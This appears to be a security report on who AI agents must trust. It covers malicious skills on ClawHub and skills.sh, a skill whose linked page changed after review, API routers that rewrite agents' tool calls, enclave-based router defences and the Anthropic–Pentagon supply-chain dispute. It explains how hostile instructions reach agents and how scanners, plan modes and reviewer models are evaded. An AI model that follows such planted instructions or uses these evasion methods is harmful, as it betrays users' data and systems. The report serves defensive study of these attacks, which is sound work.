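A skill's instructions are usually in a text file, SKILL.md, which the agent reads and follows when a task requires the skill. The furniture company's house-style skill might have the email assistant open with the customer's first name and keep replies under 150 words. A malicious version could add, also in plain English, an instruction to send a copy of each reply to another address. Whether that instruction is an attack depends on who owns the address and whether the company wanted the copies, and a scan of the file can't determine either.

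Malicious skills also have an advantage over other prompt injections. Developers can train a model not to trust instructions in emails and web pages, but users install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions. Google Cloud warns that instruction files like these can influence which tools a coding agent uses, which files it trusts and what it does automatically.

The agent follows the skill with the user's permissions. According to Snyk, OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, has access to the command line, files and stored credentials, can send messages, and keeps a memory between sessions. Deleting a skill may not undo its effects. VirusTotal found one whose installer copied text into the files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs, so the text would remain after the skill was deleted. That skill's author described it as a harmless experiment, but the same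 method could permanently weaken an agent's safety rules.

### ClawHub before and after scanning

Most OpenClaw users get their skills from ClawHub, its public marketplace. In early February 2026, according to Snyk, anyone could publish there with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. By then, VirusTotal had analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills and found hundreds of malicious ones, including 314 from one account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites early reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills and that Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills it analysed to be malicious.

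ClawHub responded by checking skills with VirusTotal and a second scanner, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of any they flagged as malicious. Unit 42 then studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that users could still download.

Two of the skills were fake assistants for TradingView, a site for traders, and led to malware that steals data from Macs. They used the same lure as more than 300 of the skills from February, but one had passed ClawHub's automated audit and the other had no verdict. A third skill hid its malware in a file padded with 22 MB of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had reported it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

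The remaining two needed no conventional malware. One got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, so that the operator could buy a new token before they did. The other, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and money transfers. Before answering, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. It then recommended them through referral links for the publisher's profit. The publisher could change the list at any time.

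A scanner would find little unusual in money-radar's behaviour, since many honest skills fetch data and many honest websites earn commission. The harm is that users took the recommendations for impartial advice. If the guarantee is "the agent recommends what suits the user", the TCB includes the skill's publisher and whoever controls that website.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so its finding proves that the scanners missed some malware but not how much. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

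### What the counts measure

Several other organisations have published counts. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* and an announcement by Zenity (2026), a company that secures agents, each cover several marketplaces. VirusTotal returned to the subject in October with *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). HEAL Security summarises findings from the security company Manifold, and ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises findings from another security company, AIR.

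| Source | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, February 2026 | Just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills | Hundreds malicious, 314 of them from one account |
| Snyk, early 2026 | 3,984 skills from major marketplaces | 76 confirmed malicious (1.9%) |
| Manifold, June 2026 | 1,508 ClawHub plugins | 23 with misleading official names; no malicious code |
| Zenity, August 2026 | Skills in public registries, with no total given | Dozens malicious |
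| VirusTotal, October 2026 | 35,878 submitted skills | Some malicious skills hide instructions from reviewers |
| AIR, November 2026 | Public code repositories, with no total given | 487 carrying the same malware kit |

These results cannot be combined into a single infection rate. VirusTotal's February figure is high partly because one account produced about a tenth of everything VirusTotal had analysed. Its October sample consists of skills that people submitted, and they may have been more likely to submit suspicious ones. Snyk reports that 13.4% of skills (about 530) had at least one critical security issue, but it confirmed only 76 as malicious. At least eight of the malicious skills were still on ClawHub when the *Technical Report* (2026) on this analysis appeared.

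AIR's count is of repositories, and many of them have little to do with skills. The campaign, which AIR calls TrojanPony, began in July with fake "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code and similar agents. The copies worked like the originals but installed a Windows trojan that can download a program for stealing credentials. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, breaks down the total:

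- 413 forks (one-click copies of a repository) of the malicious skills
- 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI
- 20 repositories hijacked from legitimate developers
- 3 fake AI desktop apps

Forking the fake game does not run its code, and ThreatRoundup reports that bots made 50 of the forks. The forks matter mainly because they keep the malware available now that the attacker's original account has been deleted.

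Install counts also overstate the number of victims. Zenity found a malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs, which had reached the top 150 on a popular registry. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of skills on skills.sh, a directory run by the cloud company Vercel, had 1.7 million installs. That figure includes repeat installs by the same user. The attackers had also copied legitimate skills and added instructions to steal credentials only after people had downloaded them, so some of those installs were of a harmless version. Zenity could not say how many people lost data.

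Most of these organisations sell security products, and Zenity announced its findings together with a new service for testing skills, so they have a reason to prefer alarming numbers. But there is little doubt that malicious skills existed, because ClawHub, Vercel and Microsoft removed ones that researchers reported. Claims about how many users the skills reached are harder to check.

### A link that changed after approval

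In June 2026, AIR showed how a skill can pass review and then become dangerous without its own files changing. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traces the experiment through AIR's report and GitHub records. Two AIR researchers, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, wrote a competent skill for designing a brand's web page. It told the agent to consult online documentation for a real Google design tool, but the link led to a website that AIR controlled. After the skill passed its checks, AIR changed the website's content.

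*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, had marked the skill safe. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The demonstration would be just as informative if it had reached only a hundred. The skill's new instructions were deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address.

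Hoppe points out that an honest author might have written the same skill. New tools change quickly, so it makes sense to send an agent to the latest documentation. The only thing wrong with the file was the address, and a reviewer would have had to know where Google hosts the tool to notice. Scanning the file's wording more carefully would probably not have helped, because nothing in the wording was malicious.

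Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something changes after a system checks it but before the system acts on it. Zheng and Yang's *CONTINUITY* tries to close this gap between an agent's security checks. A review of a skill covers the files the reviewer saw and, at best, the linked pages as they were that day. For example, the skills.sh audit page for *virustotal-automation* (2026) records a pass from the security company Socket on 16 February 2026 and identifies the exact version Socket examined. A user who installs the skill months later may notice only the word "Pass", and not the date or version.

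The TCB of an approved skill therefore includes its author for as long as the author can update it. It also includes whoever controls each page the agent takes instructions from, and someone else can gain that control by buying the page's domain after it expires.

### Who joins the TCB with each defence

Marketplaces and users have four main ways to reduce these risks.

| Defence | Whom the user relies on | Whom the user no longer has to trust |
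|---|---|---|
| Marketplace scanning | The marketplace, the scanner's makers and any model that the scanner uses | Nobody: the publisher can still harm the user if the scanner misses something |
| Verified publisher names | The marketplace's identity checks, the publisher, and anyone who can take over the publisher's account | Strangers who imitate the publisher |
| Frozen content | The author and reviewer of that version, and the program that checks it for changes | Anyone who later alters the frozen files |
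| Narrow permissions | Whoever chooses the permissions, and the software that enforces them | The publisher, for any action that the permissions rule out |

**Scanning** has improved since antivirus programs failed to flag the fake Yahoo Finance skill. VirusTotal now also has a language model read each skill in full and summarise what it would do, and this exposed the fake skill's malicious download. But the model has to read text that an attacker wrote, and Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, says the most dangerous skills are designed to "neutralize LLM analysis". According to the vendor blog Penligent, OpenClaw itself warns that a clean VirusTotal scan cannot rule out every abuse written in plain language.

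Scanners can miss malware even when it is in the package, so a pass is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one of the TrojanPony skills was still on skills.sh on 29 November with passes from three companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk. Zahn also cites June tests in which the security firm Trail of Bits got past the scanners then built into skills.sh, usually in under an hour.

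Stricter scanners can reject more harmless skills. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) ran NVIDIA's scanner, without its optional language-model analysis, on the skills used by one small company. Almost all of the 15 skills it advised against installing were official plugins from software vendors. Suppose that a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 2% are malicious, which is close to Snyk's rate. A scanner that caught all 200 malicious skills but also rejected 28% of the harmless ones, as in Churchill's test, would block about 2,700 harmless skills. The true rate of false alarms may be lower, because several of the official plugins help users write commands and hooks, which resemble what the scanner looks for. Even so, a marketplace that wants to keep its publishers has a reason to set its scanners leniently.

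Zenity's service runs each skill with a live agent in an isolated environment, supplies fake credentials as bait, and records what happens. This can reveal instructions that the agent fetches from elsewhere, which a scan of the files would miss. But it tests the skill only at one moment, so a test of AIR's skill before AIR changed the website would have found nothing harmful. Repeating the test regularly would shorten the time a change goes unnoticed.

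**Verified names** address a weakness that Manifold found on ClawHub in June. Plugin names there can include a prefix that looks like the publishing organisation's name, and 557 of the 1,508 plugins had one. Unrelated accounts had published 23 of these under the prefixes @openclaw and @clawhub. ClawHub's rules prohibited this, but it had not enforced them consistently. On npm, only members of an organisation can publish under its prefix. Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and within two days ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and created a way to dispute names. Manifold found no outright malicious code in the versions it reviewed. According to VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*, the danger was that people would trust the plugins because of their names and a later update could then harm them.

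A verified name helps only if the user knows which publisher to look for. The fake skills in the TrojanPony campaign came from a different account than the originals, but many users would not know which account was the original author's. Verification also cannot detect a stolen account. The 20 hijacked repositories belonged to a real developer, and the attacker changed them with a stolen token, so a badge would have correctly identified the owner without showing that someone else had changed the code. Similarly, a valid signature on one file does not show that the other files it loads are safe. TrojanPony started its malware through a genuine program with a valid signature, which then loaded a malicious file stored next to it.

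**Freezing** a skill means pinning the whole package by its hash. This would have protected people who installed Zenity's copied skills while they were still harmless, but it would not have stopped AIR's demonstration, in which the package stayed the same. To stop that, the marketplace would also have to store a copy of every page that contains instructions for the agent, or reject skills that rely on outside instructions. Stored documentation goes out of date, and someone has to review each new copy.

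When a marketplace deletes a malicious skill, the skill usually stays on users' computers. TechRadar reports Zenity's warning that people who had installed the skills removed by Vercel and Microsoft still had to delete them by hand. Freezing makes the record of exactly what each user installed more reliable, which would at least make it easier to find who needs a warning.

**Narrow permissions** are the only defence here that can limit the damage when everyone has misjudged a skill. VirusTotal recommends running skills in a sandbox, allowing connections only to approved hosts, and making the agent's permanent instruction files read-only by default. If the email assistant can't run programs, a skill that tells it to install one will fail. If the assistant can't connect to unknown websites, it can't fetch new instructions from them. The skill's author is then no longer in the TCB for the guarantee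 "no skill installs software on the laptop".

A malicious house-style skill could still add a recipient to a reply, so its author stays in the TCB for "no customer email leaves the company". Narrow permissions also wouldn't make money-radar's advice impartial if its publisher wrote the recommendations into the skill itself. OpenClaw's users often want an agent that can run commands and change files anywhere, so permissions narrow enough to contain a bad skill would remove much of the functionality they installed OpenClaw for.

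Reading a skill before installing it is easier than reading a program, but the reader needs some idea of what to look for. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* notes that the people who install skills are often ordinary employees, not developers. Hoppe prefers writing one's own skills. That is impractical for a skill with thousands of lines of scripts, but the furniture company could write a page of house-style rules in an afternoon. It would then be trusting the employees who can edit the file instead of an outside author.

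## API routers: measured tampering and an attested replacement

A company can write its own skills, but it usually can't inspect an API router that someone else runs. Developers accept this because a router lets them switch models easily and use one key for several providers. Some routers also charge less than the providers do, or serve countries where a provider doesn't sell access.

### Why a router can read and change everything

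Internet services normally encrypt their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which stops outsiders from reading or altering data in transit. When a developer uses a router, the harness's TLS connection ends at the router, which decrypts each request and sends it to the provider over a separate TLS connection. The router therefore holds the full unencrypted text, including customers' emails and any passwords in the prompt. The reply comes back the same way, so the router can change a tool call before the harness receives it.

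A rewritten tool call can still be valid in form, so the harness has no reason to reject it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, found that no provider gives clients a cryptographic way to check that a reply is the one the model produced. They describe four things a malicious router can do:

- Copy passwords and keys from the traffic, which changes nothing that the client could notice.
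- Rewrite a command, for example so that it downloads a program from the attacker's server.
- Replace the name of a software package with a similar name that the attacker has registered.
- Make such changes only under certain conditions, so that a short test finds nothing.

A request may also pass through several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) repeats an example from the study in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from a second company, which sends requests through OpenRouter, a large commercial router, to the provider. All three intermediaries can read and change the text, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others.

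### Tests of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they opened an account on each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox. The sandbox carried out every tool call that came back and recorded the effects. They also planted AWS credentials and a cryptocurrency key where the routers could see them, to find out whether anyone would use them.

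| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money with the planted cryptocurrency key | 0 | 1 |

These figures are minimums, because the table would not include a router that copied a credential without using it, or one that attacked only under conditions the researchers never met. One of the two conditional attackers waited until it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only when an agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go.

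The sample of paid routers is too small to show whether they are safer than free ones. One of the 28 paid routers was malicious (3.6%), compared with 2% of the free ones, but the true rate for paid routers could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. No paid router used a planted credential, but there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none in a sample of 28 even if paid routers did this as often as free ones.

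### The decoys

Liu and colleagues also studied how an honest router can expose its users. They leaked one of their OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators share access. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens. This traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, and whoever controls a shared key can see the traffic that uses it. They couldn't tell from the logs whether router operators or other people had used the key.

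The researchers then set up poorly secured routers as decoys on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. Strangers found them and began sending real users' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and 440 Codex sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that all 440 sessions could run shell commands. In 401 of them, the agent ran commands without asking, so a malicious owner of the decoys could have run programs on those users' machines by simply rewriting a command.

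The users of those sessions had not chosen the decoys and probably didn't know about them. If a router operator buys access from another supplier to save money, the TCB for its customers' guarantees includes that supplier and every supplier upstream of it.

### What this says about mainstream gateways

The 2% figure covers only the cheap end of the router market. Liu and colleagues sampled mostly from Chinese-language shops and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of the free routers. They left out enterprise and invitation-only routers. Their results show that some operators abuse their position, but not how often this happens at OpenRouter or at a large cloud company.

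*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested somewhat more conventional services and found no malicious code. It covered 20 routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, had English websites and took credit cards or PayPal. The researchers sent them harmless requests for code and setup instructions in two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart, and examined 3,332 replies. If the replies are independent, the rate of detectable injection for such requests is below 0.09%, with 95% confidence. But the requests contained no credentials, and the researchers did not execute any tool calls. The test would have missed a router that attacks only autonomous agents working on Rust projects.

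Wu and colleagues did find other problems in the first round. Four routers returned tool calls although the request had forbidden them, and a fifth returned calls to a search tool that had not been offered. Most of the 32 calls came from one router, and there were none in the second round. The calls were harmless, and the router, the provider or a fault in translating between formats could have caused them. Even so, a harness should itself check that it has allowed a tool before running it.

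Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did for the same request. The routers could have added hidden instructions or overstated the count. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that router charged for the extra tokens. In the first round, nine of the 20 routers also gave answers noticeably different from those of the official service. Some of them may have substituted a cheaper model, but different settings or instructions could have had the same effect.

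A company that runs its own router doesn't depend on an outside operator, but it still depends on the router's software. The poisoned releases of LiteLLM in March 2026 put attackers in the same position as a malicious operator. Crosley also describes a flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-84377, that let anyone with a login make the router send the company's provider keys to a server they controlled. LiteLLM released fixes in August 2026.

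### Three defences on the client's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can set up without the provider's help. Crosley reports the results, which come from artificial examples the researchers generated.

| Defence | Rewritten commands caught | Swapped packages caught | Conditional attacks caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not tested | 1.0% |
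| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | None | None | None | None |

The policy gate blocks any command that downloads from a website or installs a package that is not on an approved list. It did well against attackers who didn't know about it, but missed every attack when the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about it and, for example, placed malicious code on an approved website. Anomaly screening scores how suspicious each tool call looks. Reducing its false alarm rate to 1% cut the share of rewritten commands it caught to 43.5%, and it then caught almost no swapped packages.

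The transparency log records requests, replies and a hash of each raw reply. After an attack, it can help a company work out which sessions went through a bad router, but it can't stop the attack.

None of these defences can compare a tool call with the one the model produced. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign each tool call, along with a random number from the client, so that the harness can detect a change before acting on the call. If providers adopted this, it would stop tampering, but a router could still copy secrets because it reads the request before the provider receives it.

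### When a coding agent receives a forged tool call

A forged tool call does harm only if the agent carries it out. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in July whether Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode would do so. They built a malicious router and wrote 400 harmful tool calls, 100 each for running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing malicious dependencies.

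The agents worked on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems from GitHub. For each task, the researchers recorded the model's replies during a normal run, then replayed them to the agent with one altered. Any change in the agent's behavior therefore came from the tampering and not from chance variation in the model. Of the four tampering methods, the crudest replaced the whole reply with a malicious call, and the subtlest generated a new reply in which the explanation matched the call. Each combination of agent and method had 1,200 runs, one for each harmful call on each task.

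The agents blocked none of the injected calls, even in several modes stricter than those that let an agent run commands without asking. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, is meant to limit the agent to reading files and making a plan. According to Fu and colleagues, a prompt instruction enforces this limit, so it has no effect on a tool call the router injects. Some modes ask a second model to review risky actions, but the review requests went through the same malicious router.

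Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so their study doesn't show how often people would notice a forged command. Users who judged the agent only by its results would probably miss the attack, because tampering reduced the share of tasks Claude Code completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points across four models.

Two added defences helped in part. A list of approved websites and packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how the router had altered the reply. Four LLM reviewers, which the researchers contacted directly, bypassing the router, blocked 39% to 64%. Harmless calls made up 9% to 53% of everything these reviewers blocked.

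The approved list did much worse here than in the study by Liu and colleagues, mainly because the attacks were more varied. All the attacks in the earlier benchmark involved a download or an installation. In the later one, 123 of the 400 calls created or edited a file. The list checked only commands, so an attacker could use these calls to write a bug directly into the company's code without downloading anything from a suspicious website.

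These percentages are rough because they come from only three tasks and one run of each combination, and they don't measure how often routers attack. But a company that uses a malicious router can't rely on its coding agent to stop the attack, because the agent's safeguards mostly depend on replies coming from the model.

### How AEGIS keeps the operator out

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a router designed to remove its operator from the TCB. AEGIS handles all readable text inside an enclave, a region that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and from the computer's administrator. It requires no changes from the provider.

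The client also needs to know what is running in the enclave. When the enclave loads a program, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement containing that measurement, and the client can trace the signature back to the hardware's maker. This proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless, so someone still has to read its source code.

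Xie and colleagues put only the relay, the part that passes requests and replies along, inside the enclave. Logins, provider accounts and billing stay on the operator's ordinary computer, the host, which they assume to be malicious. The system works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the relay's source code, its build instructions and the expected measurement. The operator signs this record and enters it in a public log that reveals any later change.
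2. The client, or a coding agent working for them, reads the code, builds the program and checks that the measurement matches. From then on, the client accepts only that measurement.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the client's machine, called the sidecar, sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave replies with an attestation that includes this number, the measurement and a hash of the certificate that identifies its end of the encrypted connection.
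4. The sidecar checks the signature and all three values. If any of them is wrong, it sends nothing. Otherwise it sends the request and the client's router key.
5. The enclave passes the router key to the host, which checks the account and chooses a provider. The host returns the provider's name and a credential, but it cannot supply an internet address. The enclave looks up the address in a list inside the measured program.
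6. The enclave sends the text of the request to the provider unchanged. It returns the reply unchanged, piece by piece as it arrives.
7. The enclave tells the host how many tokens the request used, so that the operator can bill for it.

The sidecar checks the enclave before sending any text because text cannot be recalled once sent. The most comparable open-source router instead signs its replies and lets the client verify them afterwards. A signature at the end of a reply could also come too late, because a coding agent may act on the first part before the rest arrives.

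### What AEGIS guarantees

The confidentiality property covers the content of requests and replies. The host can still see their length and timing, the number of tokens, the account and the provider. If two requests match in all these respects, the host cannot do noticeably better than guess which one the client sent.

The other main property is faithful relay. The provider receives exactly what the client sent, and the client accepts only what the provider returned. Let *b* be the text the client sends and *b′* the text the provider receives. Let *r* be the provider's reply and *r′* the reply the client accepts. For any malicious host with realistic computing power:

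Pr[*b′* ≠ *b* or *r′* ≠ *r*] ≤ negl(*λ*)

Here *λ* is the security parameter, roughly the length of the cryptographic keys, and negl(*λ*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *λ*. Longer keys therefore make the chance of successful tampering vanishingly small, though the host can still make a request fail. The proof assumes that the hardware and encryption work and that the relay's code copies text unchanged. Xie and colleagues support the last assumption with tests and code review, and leave a full machine-checked proof to future work.

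With AEGIS, replies arrive as a stream of encrypted pieces whose sizes remain visible, and Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed text from such sizes. A router's operator is well placed to do this because they can watch every connection and use their own accounts to collect encrypted samples of text they know. Padding the pieces to equal sizes would help, but the prototype doesn't do this.

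### Size, speed and the planted faults

In the researchers' tests, all four kinds of attack worked on an ordinary router and none worked on AEGIS. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with about a second for the model's reply. The same code running outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. AEGIS added 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request.

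The trusted path in AEGIS is 851 lines of code, short enough to read in an afternoon. A count that includes some supporting code gives 1,236 lines for AEGIS and 10,434 for the comparable open-source router. Much of the difference is because AEGIS leaves payment and the choice of provider outside the enclave and does not convert requests between formats.

To test whether clients could realistically audit the relay, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults that broke its security rules and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. Neither reported a problem in the clean version. The result is encouraging, but Xie and colleagues don't treat it as proof that an audit would be complete. One missed fault could leak every prompt, and a malicious operator would probably hide it better than researchers running a test.

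### Who still has to be trusted

AEGIS removes the router's operator from the TCB for the content of prompts and replies, but other parties remain or join.

| Still trusted | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Hardware vendor | A flaw in the hardware could expose the enclave's memory or let the operator forge an attestation |
| The client's verifier (the sidecar) | If it skips a check, it could send text to any program |
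| Build process | A malicious compiler or software toolkit could add code that nobody sees in the relay's source |
| Certificate authorities | These organisations vouch for websites' identities, and a false certificate could let an impostor receive requests |
| Provider | It reads every prompt and can return any tool call |

The enclave could store the provider's own key instead of relying on certificate authorities. But providers replace their keys regularly, and each change would require a new version of the relay and a new audit. Removing the provider from the table would require it to run its models inside attested hardware too.

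AEGIS would prevent only some of the problems that Wu and colleagues looked for. The operator could not add hidden instructions or change the name of the requested model, because the enclave sends the request text, including the model name, unchanged. The operator could still overcharge, since the host keeps the billing records.

If the furniture company uses only one provider, it would do better to connect to that provider directly. That removes the router from the TCB without adding an enclave, an audit or a hardware vendor. AEGIS makes more sense for a company that needs several providers and doesn't want to trust the router's operator.

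### Weaknesses in the hardware

AEGIS's guarantees assume that the enclave hardware is sound and do not cover physical attacks. Its prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves. An operator could build a similar router on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, which protect a virtual machine from the owner of the server it runs on, but researchers repeatedly broke both technologies in 2025 and 2026.

A forged attestation would be the most damaging failure because the operator could run any program while presenting the measurement of the audited relay. The sidecar would accept the measurement and send the text to that program. The relay's small size would offer no protection because the relay would not be running.

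Several attacks on AMD's technology need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret behind the attestation keys on the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had tied these keys to the version of the processor's security software, so that a machine running an old, vulnerable version could not pass as an updated one. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) both report ways to read and change a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation.

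These attacks require deep control of the server, which a router operator with their own hardware would have. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that Mior needs control of the software that runs the virtual machines and the software that starts the server. AMD's first fix for Mior dates from August 2026, but AMD did not plan to give server makers another until December. The Hacker News also describes two more attacks on AMD processors, StackWarp in January and Skyfall in November.

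Other attacks require physical access to the machine. According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP by monitoring the traffic to a server's memory chips. In some cases these included the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines. TEE.fail also showed how stolen attestation keys can defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI processors. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) forged attestations on Intel TDX with a small circuit board that takes minutes to install and, according to The Hacker News, costs less than $200 to build.

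AMD and Intel don't promise to stop physical attacks such as TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position.

The link between an attestation and an encrypted connection can also fail. *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of making this link. None prevented an attacker from showing the client a genuine server's attestation while diverting the client's data to a compromised machine. The flaw affected a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp. AEGIS also links its attestation to the connection, and a machine-checked model of its protocol showed no such problem. But the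 model assumes ideal cryptography, and AEGIS's design separately assumes that the attestation hardware is sound.

The risk from the physical attacks depends on who can reach the server. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped find an earlier attack of this kind, mentions data centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible threats. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that an outsider would struggle to get past the guards and biometric checks at a Google data centre. But a router operator who owns the server can open it. In the AEGIS prototype, AWS controls the building and the operator only rents the machine. An Intel or AMD attestation identifies the kind of processor running the relay but not its location, which could be the operator's own office.

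## The model provider: the dispute over Anthropic in Pentagon systems

A company that drops its API router and connects directly to a model provider still sends the provider every prompt, and the provider still decides how the model behaves. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War) went to court over whether that influence makes a provider a security risk. Two courts gave different answers, the Northern District of California in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) and the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (25 September 2026).

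### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its usage policy allowed some uses that the commercial policy did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production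 Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth made the formal designation.

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the executive's questions made Michael doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

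### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which began as a 2010 measure on defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
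| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No: the law covers covert acts, not open positions on contract terms | Yes: the law requires no bad motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

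The rulings on the definitions can both be correct because the laws use different words. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny. The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, since they concern the same officials and largely the same events.

Rita Lin, the California judge, thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. The day after it, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

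The D.C. Circuit voted 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

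On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect.

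### Is a supplier that says no a security risk?

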